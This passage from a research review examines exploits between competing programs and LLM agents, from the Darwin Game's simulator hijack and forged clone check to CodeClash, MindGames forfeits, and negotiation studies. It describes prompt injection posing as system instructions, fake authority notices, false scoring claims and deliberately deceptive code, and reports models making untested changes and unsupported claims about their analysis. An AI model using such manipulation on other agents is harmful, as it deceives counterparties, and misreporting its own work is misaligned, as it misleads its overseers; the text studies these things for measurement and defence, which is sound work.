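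### Simulators and clones in the Darwin Game

The best-documented exploits by hand-written agents come from a contest on the discussion site LessWrong, because the organiser published the game engine and every entry afterwards. *The Darwin Game* (lsusr, 2020) describes a contest in which two bots play each other for at least 100 turns. On each turn, both choose a whole number from 0 to 5. If the numbers add up to 5 or less, each bot scores its own number, and otherwise neither scores. Two bots that cooperate by alternating between 2 and 3 earn about 250 points each in 100 turns. Every entry starts with 100 copies in a common pool, and its share of all the points in one round becomes its share of the pool in the next.

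A bot could also read its opponent's source code and simulate the opponent by running that code privately to see what it would do. This meant running a program written by someone who wanted to beat the bot. lsusr ruled that contestants simulated each other at their own risk. They were not allowed to attack the game engine, but their code could attack an opponent that was simulating it. If an attack disabled a bot, lsusr would disqualify that bot, not the attacker, and restart the tournament without it.

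Under this rule, an entry gained little by crashing a simulator, because the simulator left the game and every remaining entry benefited from its absence. The contestant Measure used a better strategy, keeping a faulty simulator running and making it lose.

Measure's entry, MeasureBot, exploited AbstractSpyTreeBot, whose author had posted its code a week before entries closed. AbstractSpyTreeBot ran an opponent's code inside its own program without isolating it. When it started a simulated copy of MeasureBot, the copy searched up through the chain of running functions for any object with a `move` function that wasn't a MeasureBot, and replaced that function with one that always returned 0. AbstractSpyTreeBot would then offer 0 for the rest of the match while MeasureBot took 5 a turn.

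One commenter expected a score of 500 to 0. MeasureBot's code suggests about 490, because the MeasureBot in the real match could not detect that the simulated copy had succeeded and switched to 5 only after a few zeros. That is still nearly double what cooperation would have earned. The attempt also lost almost no points against a bot that did not simulate, because the hostile code then had no target. In the break-even formula, c was close to zero, so even a very rare fault made the attempt worthwhile.

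The pool began with 54 entries, so MeasureBot met AbstractSpyTreeBot in only about one match in 54, which limited its total gain. An extra 240 points in each of those matches averages about 4.4 points per match over all its matches, or a little under 2% of what a cooperating bot earned. Shares compound from round to round, so ten rounds at that rate would increase MeasureBot's share by roughly a fifth if nothing else changed.

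lsusr's report on the first two rounds gave the exploit more credit than that. MeasureBot and another entry, EarlyBirdMimicBot, had risen to the top, and the report called it no coincidence that these two exploited previously unknown flaws in other bots. But lsusr later discovered that AbstractSpyTreeBot was missing from that run, because the line of code that added it to the pool had been left inactive by mistake. MeasureBot had taken the lead without its victim. The more likely reason, which a commenter had already suggested, was that it did very well against the simple bots that lsusr had added to the pool, such as one that always played 1.

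The mistake allows a rough comparison, because lsusr completed the run without AbstractSpyTreeBot, the exploit's victim, and then held the official tournament with it included. In the first run, MeasureBot was still alive at round 500 and came third. In the official tournament, it led for the first 20 rounds and died out at round 436. One would expect the opposite if the exploit had been decisive. One run of each kind proves little, especially since lsusr described the last few hundred rounds of the first run as a random walk, but there is no sign that the exploit improved MeasureBot's final place.

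EarlyBirdMimicBot won both runs, and its exploit probably mattered more. Ten players had agreed to enter CloneBots, which shared most of their code, and eight did. The clones cooperated perfectly with each other until round 90 and treated everyone else more and more aggressively as the game went on. Each clone recognised the others by comparing the opponent's source code with its own. The code had to match except in a marked section at the end, where each player could write private instructions for the later rounds.

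This comparison, a sender check, had a flaw. The clones split the source code into lines with a standard Python function that treats an obscure control character, the group separator, as the end of a line, but Python doesn't treat it that way when running a program. The contestant Multicore, who had joined the group, copied the clones' code but replaced the line breaks after the first comment in the main function with group separators. The check therefore found the same lines as in the clones' own code, while Python treated them as one long comment, skipped it, and ran the instructions Multicore had written underneath.

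Multicore spent more than eight hours finding this trick, and other players had looked for one and failed. The clones' organiser had kept the code private and had left an obvious hole in it to see which members would report it. One member had suggested requiring each private section to fit on one line, and said afterwards that the group should have adopted the rule.

EarlyBirdMimicBot cooperated with the clones rather than taking points from them directly, and both sides earned their 250. Its advantage was that the clones left it alone while they fought everyone else. It took the lead between rounds 21 and 40 of the official game, and no clone survived to round 90.

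This fits the idea that the forged identity decided the game, but EarlyBirdMimicBot had other strengths. It gave way to stubborn opponents early on, when there were many in the pool. Multicore had also persuaded two people to enter bots that would give EarlyBirdMimicBot easy points. Nobody reports rerunning the tournament with a version that fails the clones' check, although anyone with the published code could do so. In a third run, the organiser's engine had several bugs. EarlyBirdMimicBot died out in round 243 and a clone won, so errors in the match server changed the result more than any contestant's exploit visibly did.

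Unusually, the Darwin Game's records also include attacks that were considered or prepared but never carried out. Three people asked lsusr what would happen if a bot crashed the game while simulating hostile code. One clone author wrote a bot to crash simulators but did not enter it. Another hid an attack on simulators in a clone's private section, set to begin after round 90, but the clone was eliminated before the attack could start.

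Fear of such attacks also affected the game. Multicore's bot simulated only opponents whose code had at most two opening brackets, on the theory that nobody could fit an attack into so little code. As a result, it simulated only the two friendly bots that Multicore had arranged. An unnecessary pair of brackets kept it from simulating another entry that would have been safe and easy to predict. RaterBot avoided the danger by counting the 2s and 3s in an opponent's code without running it, but the counts were not very informative. It died out in round 21 of the run without AbstractSpyTreeBot.

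### An exploit that nobody designed

Measure and Multicore both studied the code they attacked. The evolved tic-tac-toe player that crashed its opponents with distant opening moves had no information about their code. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, the player's author had adapted a method for evolving neural networks to play Othello. The network's outputs passed through an exponential function so that it could choose squares anywhere on an infinite board.

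An exponential function turns small differences in input into enormous differences in output. An input of 12 gives about 163,000, and an input of 20 gives about 485 million. Storing every square of a board 163,000 squares wide would mean storing more than 26 billion squares, far more than a computer's memory could hold in 1997. A small change to the network could therefore produce a move that crashed an opponent, and evolution could favour that change because the score did not distinguish a crash from good play.

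The same collection describes a false signal that arose in this way. Small robots searched for food and avoided poison, and each had a blue light that the others could see. In some experiments, the robots evolved to treat blue as a sign of food, and competing robots then evolved to shine blue next to poison. The light did not identify its sender, so the robots could not check who had sent the signal.

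These are first-hand reports from researchers, so the events probably took place. The reports are less useful for estimating how well the exploits worked. The account of the tic-tac-toe player mentions "a lot of wins" but gives no number and no final placing in the class competition.

### Whose exploits get written down

The editors of that collection chose 32 anecdotes because they were surprising, so they would not have included an evolved player that never crashed an opponent. The Battlecode record instead favours successful teams. Battlecode's *Past Years*, the organisers' archive, links to six accounts of the 2021 contest, five from teams that finished in the top twelve and one from the team that came third among high schools. A team that went out early because its robots crashed on a rival's message is unlikely to appear there, and may never have learned why it lost.

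Reporting bias can also hide successful exploits, because a team with a trick that still works has a reason to keep quiet about it until next year. Team 047 published its methods partly because it regretted how many had been lost when teams graduated. We therefore can't tell from the accounts whether exploits are more or less common than they appear, though the ones people describe are probably more dramatic than the rest.

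Only the Darwin Game allows even a rough estimate of the share of faulty opponents. Nine of the 54 entries (one in six), AbstractSpyTreeBot and the eight clones, had faults that another contestant used. That is a minimum, because nobody has searched the other entries for unused faults. It is also a poor guide to how often programmers make mistakes, because the eight clones had the same flaw in their shared code. Multicore needed to find only that one mistake to deceive all eight. Without the clones, the figure would be one in 46.

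## Experiments in which language models write the competing programs

Language models can produce far more programs than the 54 that entered the Darwin Game. A model can write a bot, see how it did, rewrite it and enter it again. Researchers can repeat this thousands of times and keep every version. These records could show how often programs contain errors and how often their opponents benefit. Researchers have published neither figure, though some of their results come close.

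### CodeClash

The largest of these experiments, *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), set eight language models against each other in six programming games. BattleSnake, Halite and RobotRumble are contests on a grid, RoboCode is a tank battle, and the other two games are poker and Core War. Each of the 28 pairs of models played ten 15-round tournaments in each game, for a total of 1,680 tournaments and 25,200 rounds.

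In each round of CodeClash, each model has up to 30 turns to edit its code. The match server, called the arena, then runs the two programs against each other many times, usually 1,000, and the program with the better overall result wins the round. Both models receive the logs before they edit again. A model keeps nothing from earlier rounds except what it wrote in its own files, and it normally has no access to its opponent's code.

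Every model begins with a simple working program, so an entry is broken only if the model's own changes broke it. The arena checks for broken entries before play. A BattleSnake entry, for example, must have a `main.py` file containing a `move` function, and a RoboCode entry must be Java code that compiles. If only one model's code passes, that model wins the round without playing. If neither passes, the round is a tie.

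The main text and appendices don't give the share of rounds decided by forfeit. Yang and colleagues say that models "occasionally" broke their code in early trials. Forfeits apparently continued after that, since the instructions for a later analysis of the tournaments state that a score may be 0% or 100% even when no games were played. The researchers have released the arena logs, so someone could count the forfeits. The number matters because a win by forfeit counts the same in the ratings as a win in play.

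The count would still miss many faults, because a program can pass the check and then crash in a position its author did not foresee, or take too long to respond. In BattleSnake, failing to make a legal move ends the game. The round's score records such a failure as an ordinary loss, and distinguishing it from bad play requires searching the logs for crashes and illegal moves.

CodeClash also gives bots few chances to make the errors found in the three-agent market. Its bots mostly send moves to the arena rather than messages to each other, so they have no sender to check. The remaining errors are mainly crashes, delays and illegal moves, which usually benefit an opponent without any effort on its part.

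### Untested changes

The nearest thing to an estimate of how often models enter faulty code is how often they skip testing. The researchers had GPT-5 read records of the editing phases and judge whether the model had tested its final changes. On a sample of 100 records, GPT-5 agreed with the majority of three human readers 94% of the time. A chart in *CodeClash* gives these results:

| Model | Rounds with tested changes |
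|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% |
| GPT-5 mini | 33% |
| o3 | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% |
| Grok Code Fast | 18% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 18% |

The models skipped these tests although their instructions suggested running them. A new version counted as tested if it did well in trial games or if the model tested the behaviour that had changed. If it lost its trial games and the model entered it anyway, it counted as untested. Rounds in which the model changed nothing important also counted as tested, so the true share of changes that models tested is somewhat lower than the share in the table.

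Testing varied a lot between games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 95% of Core War rounds but in only 27% of RoboCode rounds, even though a RoboCode entry that does not compile forfeits the round. The model may have compiled the code without testing how the tank behaved, which the instructions given to GPT-5 did not count as a test.

Most untested changes probably work, so these figures don't measure how often models enter broken programs. But even a small risk per round adds up over a tournament. If one untested change in fifty broke the program, a rate invented here for illustration, Qwen3 Coder, which leaves 82% of its rounds untested, would enter broken code at least once in about 22% of 15-round tournaments. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which leaves 44% untested, would do so in about 12%. The forfeit count would help to estimate the real rate.

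How long a fault survives also depends on whether the model identifies why it lost. The logs cover hundreds or thousands of games per round, but most models only read the first few lines of one file or calculated their win rate. Except for the two Claude models, every model made edits in more than 65% of rounds that GPT-5 judged to be unsupported by the model's own analysis or tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read more of the logs, but in 46% of BattleSnake rounds it made unsupported claims about why it had lost.

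Yang and colleagues also report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of rounds overall but less than a third of rounds that followed a loss, which they take as evidence that models adapt badly. Part of the drop must come from the strength of the opponents, since a model loses mostly to better opponents and then plays the same opponent again. Still, a model that misreads why it lost is unlikely to notice a bug in its opponent's program, such as a crash whenever a snake approaches from the left.

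An earlier version of *CodeClash* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 played 150 rounds of RobotRumble against gigachad, the best human-written bot with public code. Claude had the advantage that gigachad never changed, but its programs lost all 37,500 games. If gigachad had a fault, none of those programs triggered it often enough to win a game.

The current version replaces this match with a ladder of human-written programs, ordered from weakest to strongest, in which a model has seven rounds to beat each one. Models did much better on the ladder than in the match. In the best of five attempts, GPT-5 mini beat the 57th of 58 programs in RobotRumble and the 260th of 264 in Core War, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the 43rd and 205th. Nobody has examined whether any of the wins came from a fault in the human's code.

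### When models could read the opponent's code

Before each editing phase in one *CodeClash* experiment, each model received a copy of its opponent's code from the previous round, so it did not have to rely on guesses from logs. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro played ten tournaments per pair under this rule.

| Model | Rounds in which it opened the opponent's code | Rounds won | Change from normal play |
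|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.8% | 74.6% | +7.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.3% | 53.2% | −1.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.9% | 22.7% | −5.5 points |

The main text says the game was Core War, but an appendix says it was Halite, which fits the numbers better. GPT-5 normally won more rounds than Claude in this group of three, as expected from their Halite ratings. In Core War, however, Claude's rating is 442 points higher than GPT-5's, which implies that Claude would win about 93% of their tournaments.

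In every game, the model that inspected its opponent's code least often gained the most. Yang and colleagues conclude that models have a limited ability to analyse opponents and that frequent inspection does not necessarily help. The second conclusion is sound for these models, since Claude opened its opponent's code in almost every round and did no better than before.

The code may still have been useful. GPT-5's 12.8% is about two rounds in each 15-round tournament, and one look is enough if a fault persists. GPT-5 might also have gained because its opponents wasted some of their 30 turns on reading. The gain may even be luck. Each model played 300 rounds, but results within a tournament are closely related because the same two codebases keep meeting. If one side won every round of each tournament, the 300 rounds would carry no more information than 20 independent results, and a typical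 chance error in GPT-5's share would be about 10 points. If every round were independent, it would be under 3 points. The actual figure is somewhere in between, so a gain of 7.8 points isn't firm evidence of a real improvement.

The experiment provides even less evidence about programming errors. The researchers recorded whether a model opened the code but not whether it was looking for bugs, copying good ideas or predicting moves. Some of the programs may have had no fault that an opponent could exploit. Researchers could test this better by planting a known fault in a program, such as a crash on one unusual but legal move, and counting how often models find it and change their own code to trigger it.

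### Core War, where crashing the opponent is the game

The aim in Core War is to make opposing programs crash, whereas in most games a crash decides a match only by accident. Players write short programs called warriors in Redcode, a simple assembly language, and a simulator loads them at random positions in one circular memory. The warriors take turns executing instructions. If a warrior executes an invalid instruction, such as DAT, the process that ran it dies, and a warrior with no processes left loses.

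The classic warrior Dwarf has four instructions. The first adds 4 to a pointer, the second copies a DAT to the memory cell at that pointer, and the third jumps back to the first. The fourth is the DAT itself. Dwarf therefore places a DAT, or bomb, in every fourth cell. In a memory of 8,000 cells, it needs 2,000 bombs and 6,000 turns to go all the way round. By then it will have hit any other warrior that occupies at least four cells in a row and stays where it is, and that warrior dies when it executes the damaged cell.

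A warrior can defend itself by copying itself elsewhere, or by starting extra processes so that losing one isn't fatal. It can't defend itself as B should have done in the market, by refusing the message. Memory cells have no owner, and the simulator runs whatever it finds in them. Someone who knew only the rules could look through the log of a Core War match without finding anything the loser should have rejected. The distinction between weak play and faulty code, which is clear in the market, therefore disappears. (A warrior that crashed the simulator would be a different matter, because it would be exploiting the match server.)

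So a Core War rating measures skill at destroying other programs and surviving their attacks. We can infer little from it about how well a model does in other games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first in Core War by almost 300 rating points but fourth in poker, while GPT-5 ranked first in poker and fourth in Core War.

With more than two players, a warrior can also benefit from damage that its opponents do to each other. In six-model Core War matches, the lead changed hands in 48.4% of rounds, compared with 18.2% in two-player matches, and the winner of a round took 28.6% of the points instead of 78.0%.

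Core War is a good place to study how programs become harder to break, because the game consists entirely of programs attacking each other. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve these programs, called warriors, by repeatedly modifying and selecting them. Each round added one new warrior, which had to fight those from earlier rounds. Sakana AI, the company behind part of the research, reports in its own account, also titled *Digital Red Queen*, that the warriors' strategies became more robust as the rounds went on.

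That is expected if every old attacker stays in the pool, since a warrior that loses to any of them is less likely to be selected. A poker bot or trading agent gets no such preparation unless someone deliberately attacks it during testing. The programs that crashed against the evolved tic-tac-toe player had presumably never been tested this way.

### Programs that read each other

In CodeClash, a model could sometimes read the opponent's old code between rounds. In a program game, also called an open-source game, each player submits a program that receives the opponent's source code as input and then chooses an action.

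Letting programs read each other's code can make cooperation possible where it would otherwise fail. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Each player therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. But suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Each then earns 3. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched earns at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

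The equilibrium depends on the comparison being correct. The clones in the Darwin Game used a similar check, and Multicore's bot passed it with different code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that tried to fool the check and then defect would earn 5 instead of 3 if it succeeded, and 1 if it failed. By the break-even formula, the trick is worth trying if it can fool more than half of the opponents' checks.

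Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models understand strategic code. They showed each model 239 published strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate ten times in a row against an opponent that always cooperates. To keep models from relying on familiar names, they removed the comments and, in the hardest version, replaced every name with a meaningless string. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time with only the class names hidden and 84.2% with all names replaced.

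A model could usually tell what a program does against a harmless opponent. This test doesn't measure whether a model can tell what the program does when something unusual happens, which an attacker needs to know.

In the main experiment, the model Kimi-K2 wrote the programs for both players. Each run had ten stages. In every stage, both sides wrote a plan in plain language and turned it into a Python program, and the two programs played ten rounds. From the second stage on, each side could first study the opponent's previous program and the history of play. The researchers ran each pairing ten times in two games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins, and when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points.

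Each player had one of three goals: only to maximise its payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to deceive when it helped, including through the way its code looked. A second language model, GPT-4o, compared each new program with the opponent's previous one and recorded whether the new program tried to exploit a weakness, defended against something, copied something, tried to mislead, or showed no reaction.

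The deceptive players attempted exploitation most often, and only they used misleading code with any frequency, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents in either game. The cooperative players relied heavily on defensive code and lost only a moderate number of points to the other two kinds of player.

These attempts are the study's closest example of programs exploiting faulty opponents, but the measure is too broad to show how common that was. GPT-4o counted any "perceived weakness". A program that always cooperates in the last round has a strategic weakness, because an opponent can defect then without being punished. A program that searches the opponent's code for the word "defect" has a different weakness, because an opponent can defect without using the word. Only the second resembles a missing sender check, but the study counts both the same way. It also reports average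 payoffs per pairing, not the payoffs of the programs that attempted an exploit, so a few very successful exploits could go unnoticed among many failures.

The programs used their opponents' code much less after the first stage, when players mostly reacted to what they had seen between stages. This may have limited the damage, because a program can't be misled by code it doesn't read. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler over time, which left little room for bugs. They ended up close to Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. In the Coin Game, the programs grew more complicated until the last stage.

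One deceptive player in the Coin Game looked one move ahead by simulating its opponent with its own simple greedy player instead of running the opponent's code. This made its prediction less accurate but avoided the risk that ruined AbstractSpyTreeBot in the Darwin Game.

### Newer models

The models in these two studies are now at least a year old, and nobody seems to have repeated either study with newer models. *CodeClash* appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 with results for the same eight models, and its public leaderboard lists no others.

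A similar contest, *LLM Skirmish*, has somewhat newer models write programs that command small armies. Claude Opus 4.5 won 85 of its 100 matches and GPT 5.2 won 68, while Gemini 3 Pro won only 26, mainly because of poor results in the fourth and fifth rounds. The standings do not separate losses in battle from losses caused by broken code. Each player has at most one second of computation per frame, so slow code could cause defeats here too.

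The most relevant recent evidence comes from *SWE-Duel* (2026), in which one coding agent adds a feature to a real piece of software and hides a subtle bug in the same change. A second agent reviews the change and has to fix the bug without breaking the feature. Tests decide the winner, with no language model as judge. The reviewer wins only if the old tests, the tests for the new feature and the hidden tests for the bug all pass.

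In the *SWE-Duel* tournament of 1,500 turns among 11 participants, GPT-5.5 repaired 98.3% of the bugs it reviewed. Claude Opus 4.8 was the best at hiding bugs, beating the reviewer 27.3% of the time. In CodeClash, even the best models of 2025 often failed to work out why their own programs had lost. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The reviewer in *SWE-Duel* knows that there is a bug and which change contains it, which gives it a big advantage over an agent facing an unknown opponent.

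Models that are better at repairing code should enter fewer faulty programs, provided that they repair their own code first. But models that are better at attacking should be able to exploit more of the faults that remain. Within one family of models, bugs hidden by the newest version defeated the same reviewer far more often than bugs hidden by older versions. If newer models can also find subtle faults that they did not plant, an opponent that was safe against last year's models may no longer be safe, even though its code has not changed.

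## Experiments in which language models play and negotiate directly

A language model can also choose each move itself instead of writing a program to do so. A small program called the wrapper combines the rules, the state of the game and the other players' messages into one text, sends it to the model and passes the model's answer to the match server. The wrapper can have the same protocol errors as any hand-written bot, but the model now has to read the text to do much of the checking that B's code left out in the three-agent market.

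Language models can make errors that resemble missing sender and sequence checks in code. A model may mistake an opponent's message for an instruction from the match server, or act on an outdated game state, for example by trying to protect a player who is already out. It can also send a move that is illegal or that the server cannot read. Opponents can exploit these errors less reliably than a missing check, which fails every time, because a model may handle a message correctly in one game and mishandle it in the next.

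### Illegal moves in MindGames

The largest count of such errors comes from *MINDGAMES* (2026), a report by the organisers and participants of a competition held for the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. Seventy-six teams entered 944 agents, which played 29,571 games of four kinds. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide their troops among three battlefields. In Codenames, one player on each team of two gives one-word clues to help a partner find the team's words on a board, and the clue may not contain a word from the board. In the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the players chat before each decision. In Secret Mafia, two of the six players secretly belong to the Mafia and try to eliminate the others, and all survivors vote each day on whom to expel.

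Teams could revise their agents during an open ladder from July to October. Only the qualified teams played in the final stage.

| Game | Games with an error, open ladder | Games with an error, final stage | What the server does with an invalid action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 16.5% | 8.5% | Allows one retry; a second invalid action in a row loses the game |
| Codenames | 85.4% | 38.6% | Ends the game after an illegal clue; may skip the turn after other mistakes |
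| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0% | 0% | Replaces the action with "cooperate" |
| Secret Mafia | 77.9% | 50.3% | Removes a player after two invalid votes in a row; silently corrects errors by the doctor and detective |

The drop between stages occurred partly because the weaker teams had gone. The zeros for the Prisoner's Dilemma are largely due to the server's rule, which turns a garbled decision into "cooperate" instead of ending the game. The error can still hurt the player, because if both players meant to defect, the opponent earns 5 points instead of 1. The published logs keep the raw answers, so someone could count how often this happened.

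Most of the errors were simple. In the final stage, all 339 errors in Codenames were illegal clues, and 114 of the 125 in Colonel Blotto were badly formed answers. In 45 games of Secret Mafia, a model tried to protect a player who had already been eliminated, which is the clearest case of a model acting on an outdated game state.

Several teams worked on these problems, with mixed results. In2AI penalised invalid moves while training its small model, which then forfeited none of its 98 Colonel Blotto games and only 4 of its 69 Codenames games. STARS had its model write code to filter out illegal clues, but it still forfeited 17 of 69 games. RLGaming gave its Secret Mafia agent running notes on each player to keep it up to date, but in the team's own tests the notes lowered the win rate from 25% to 16.7%. The win rate rose to 45% only after the team trained the model on games played by a stronger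 model.

### Wins from other players' errors

In the division for small models, the team Corleone finished fourth of five in Colonel Blotto. Its agent won about 73 of 183 games, and its opponents forfeited 71 of the games. If every forfeit counted as a win, the agent won about 2 of the 112 games that ended without an error.

All of these forfeits seem to have come from one broken agent. Odyssean's entry forfeited 77 of its 79 games, and the other four agents won exactly 77 games by forfeit between them. In2AI, which came first, won only one game this way, so the broken agent had almost no effect on the top of the table. But it accounted for nearly all of Corleone's wins, because the server happened to match the two so often.

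Errors affected far more games in Secret Mafia. RLGaming's agent, which won the small-model division, made an error in 4 of its 130 games, and another player made one in 129. An opponent's fatal error ended 61 of those games. One agent again caused much of the problem, as the entry from the team Order of the Phoenix made errors in 111 of its 132 games. The seven ranked agents made 798 appearances in total, which is equivalent to about 133 six-player games, so this agent must have played in nearly all of them.

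Invalid votes can decide a game of Secret Mafia quickly because the Mafia starts with two members against four other players and wins once the others no longer outnumber it. If the Mafia kills one of the four on the first night and the server then removes another for two invalid votes, two players remain on each side and the Mafia wins before discussion has had much effect. Games that ended early lasted under three turns on average, compared with the usual eight to twelve. *MINDGAMES* therefore treats the Secret Mafia ranking as mainly a measure of surviving other agents' errors.

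The effect is harder to measure in Codenames. Of In2AI's 69 games, 31 had no error, In2AI forfeited 4, and "an opponent" forfeited 34. These groups cover all 69 games without a separate count for forfeits by In2AI's own partner, so the 34 probably include them. A partner's illegal clue loses the game for both members of the team.

These wins required no skill at exploitation, because an agent could get them just by sending valid moves until another player failed to. The teams describe methods for avoiding their own errors but none for provoking errors in other players.

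### An attacker that learns from profit alone

Wang and colleagues studied deliberate exploitation in four two-player games. One was ultimatum bargaining, the game over 100 points in which their attacker pushed GPT-OSS-120B into losing deals. In bilateral trade, a seller with costs of 40 and a buyer who values the good at 80 negotiate a price. In the public-project game, each player gains 70 if the two players' secret contributions reach 100 in total; otherwise both get their money back. In the first-price auction, both players value the item at 30, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid.

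The attacker was always GPT-5.2, and the victim was one of six models, including GPT-5.2 itself. The search started from ordinary instructions to maximise profit. In each of five rounds, a program wrote three variants of every set of instructions it had kept, tried each variant against the victim and kept the four with the highest average profit. The researchers did not tell the program what an attack looks like or label any messages as deceptive. They then ran 20 games with the original instructions and 20 with the best ones found.

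In every game except the auction, the two players have 40 points of profit to share. If the attacker takes more than 40 from a deal, the victim loses money and would have done better to refuse.

| Game | Attacker's average profit before the search, all six victims | After the search, against GPT-OSS-120B | After the search, against GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum bargaining | 20.3 to 22.0 | 65.0 | 39.1 |
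| Bilateral trade | 17.9 to 29.1 | 60.3 | 36.8 |
| Public project | 14.5 to 21.0 | 70.0 | 31.3 |
| First-price auction | 4.5 to 14.5 | 29.2 | 16.8 |

Before the search, the victims usually got about half of the bargaining profit, so a test against that fixed opponent would have made them look competent. After the search, GPT-OSS-120B paid the entire 100 points for a public project that was worth 70 points to it. In the auction, it let the attacker win for an average of less than 1 point.

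GPT-5.2 did much worse in ultimatum bargaining than its average profit suggests. For the other five victims, the attacker's and the victim's average profits add up to 40, so every game ended in a deal. For GPT-5.2, they are 39.1 and −13.1, which add up to 26, the total that 13 deals and 7 refusals would produce. GPT-5.2 therefore seems to have refused a deal in about a third of the games and lost around 20 points a game in the rest. Kimi-K2 apparently never refused a deal, but it lost only 2.4 points a game.

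The messages behind these results included urgent deadlines, extreme opening offers, false limits on what the attacker could pay and false accounts of how the game was scored. Wang and colleagues stress that the attacker did not rely mainly on prompt injection. Their appendix makes this less clear, because around half of the 21 kinds of message it lists are fake notices from the software, an auditor or some other authority. The appendix does not say how often each kind was used, so fake notices could have been a small share of the messages sent.

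The attacker could also practise repeatedly against a victim that never changed. Many competitors lack this advantage, including any agent that meets an unknown opponent only once, although a public practice ladder comes close to providing it. Rules drawn from the worst defeats raised GPT-5.2's average in ultimatum bargaining from −13.1 to 9.3, but that test used the same attacker that had caused the defeats. In preliminary tests with newly trained attackers, most of the protected victims still did well, and a minority needed further rounds of repair.

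### When an illegal move harms the sounder player

In the examples so far, the error has usually hurt the player that made it. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, found cases where it hurt the other player. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Claude negotiate with each other in three games, with 60 negotiations for each ordered pair of models.

In one ultimatum game, GPT-4 offered GPT-3.5 a fair split, and GPT-3.5 replied with an impossible exchange of money. GPT-4 recognised the mistake and corrected it twice, but while explaining the rules it also changed its own offer to one that gave away most of its money, which GPT-3.5 accepted. In another game, GPT-3.5 offered to give 30 dollars to Claude 2.1 in return for 10. Claude 2.1 accepted the trade as fair, although it had no money to give. A player tracking the state of the game would have rejected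 the proposal.

Bianchi and colleagues called this "babysitting" and suggested that someone could use it as an attack. Such an attack would be unusual because the attacker would profit by sending an invalid move instead of waiting for its opponent to make one. But the evidence is a few games picked from the logs, with no count of how often a mistake helped the player who made it. GPT-3.5 was also the weakest negotiator in several comparisons. In about 20% of its buying and selling games, it misread its goal as selling at exactly its cost of 40, which left it no profit.

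The newer experiments above do not settle whether current models still make this mistake. Wang and colleagues excluded every game with an invalid action, and *MINDGAMES* counts errors without measuring how they changed the other players' later moves. Its logs could help answer the question, because in Codenames the server announces some invalid guesses to everyone. A researcher could compare an agent's clues after such an announcement with its clues after an ordinary turn.

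### Prompt injection between competitors

A negotiation competition is a direct test of prompt injection as a way to win. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) had 253 participants write instructions for negotiating agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. Every agent played every other, in about 120,000 negotiations. The final scenarios were a lease, a job offer and the sale of a chair.

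One agent in the competition inserted text into its messages that made opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions. Whenever an opponent offered it worse terms than the opponent had revealed it would accept, the agent pressed the opponent with a question from a well-known negotiation method. The agent claimed more value for itself than any other in the competition.

It still did not win, because the ranking also counted how satisfied the opposing agents said they were with each negotiation, and it was in the bottom 4% on that measure. The overall winner prepared at length before each negotiation and had safeguards against opponents extracting its plans. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for its opponents' satisfaction.

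The satisfaction score worked like the penalty in the break-even formula, making an otherwise profitable exploit a losing strategy. If the organisers had ranked agents by value claimed alone, the injection would have come first. Its success is limited evidence of how common the weakness is among models. Every opponent was the same model with different instructions, so they could all share a single fault, like the clones in the Darwin Game. Because the entry combined the injection with a bargaining technique, the result does not show how much each contributed.

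*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market from Microsoft, compared models. Assistant agents looked for restaurants or building contractors on behalf of customers, and agents for the businesses answered their questions and made offers. To test resistance to manipulation, the researchers added misleading text to a business's public description. The text cited false awards or invented reviews, spread fear about competitors, or posed as system instructions to choose that business. A stronger version of the fake instructions added a fake emergency.

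| Model behind the customers' agents | Response to manipulation |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost unaffected by any method |
| GPT-4.1 | Little affected |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little affected, except by the stronger injection in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | Vulnerable, especially to injection |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Vulnerable to injection, false awards and invented reviews |

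Injections against the vulnerable models often captured every payment. The weaker models obeyed the injected text even though the server could identify which business had supplied each description. Each agent received a secret token when it registered and had to present it with every action.

The models that resisted manipulation had another weakness, which an honest business could use. Depending on the model and the market, the customers' agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so every time in some conditions. A business could therefore gain more by answering quickly than by lowering its price. Accepting the first offer is weak play, since a fast offer breaks no rule and the agent was free to wait for others.

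These results cover models from 2025 and a fixed set of texts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted six prepared descriptions, one of them an honest control, but this is only moderate evidence that it would resist a business that kept trying. The victim agents in Wang and colleagues' experiments also looked competent until an attacker adapted to them.

### Mistaken identity in a shared chat

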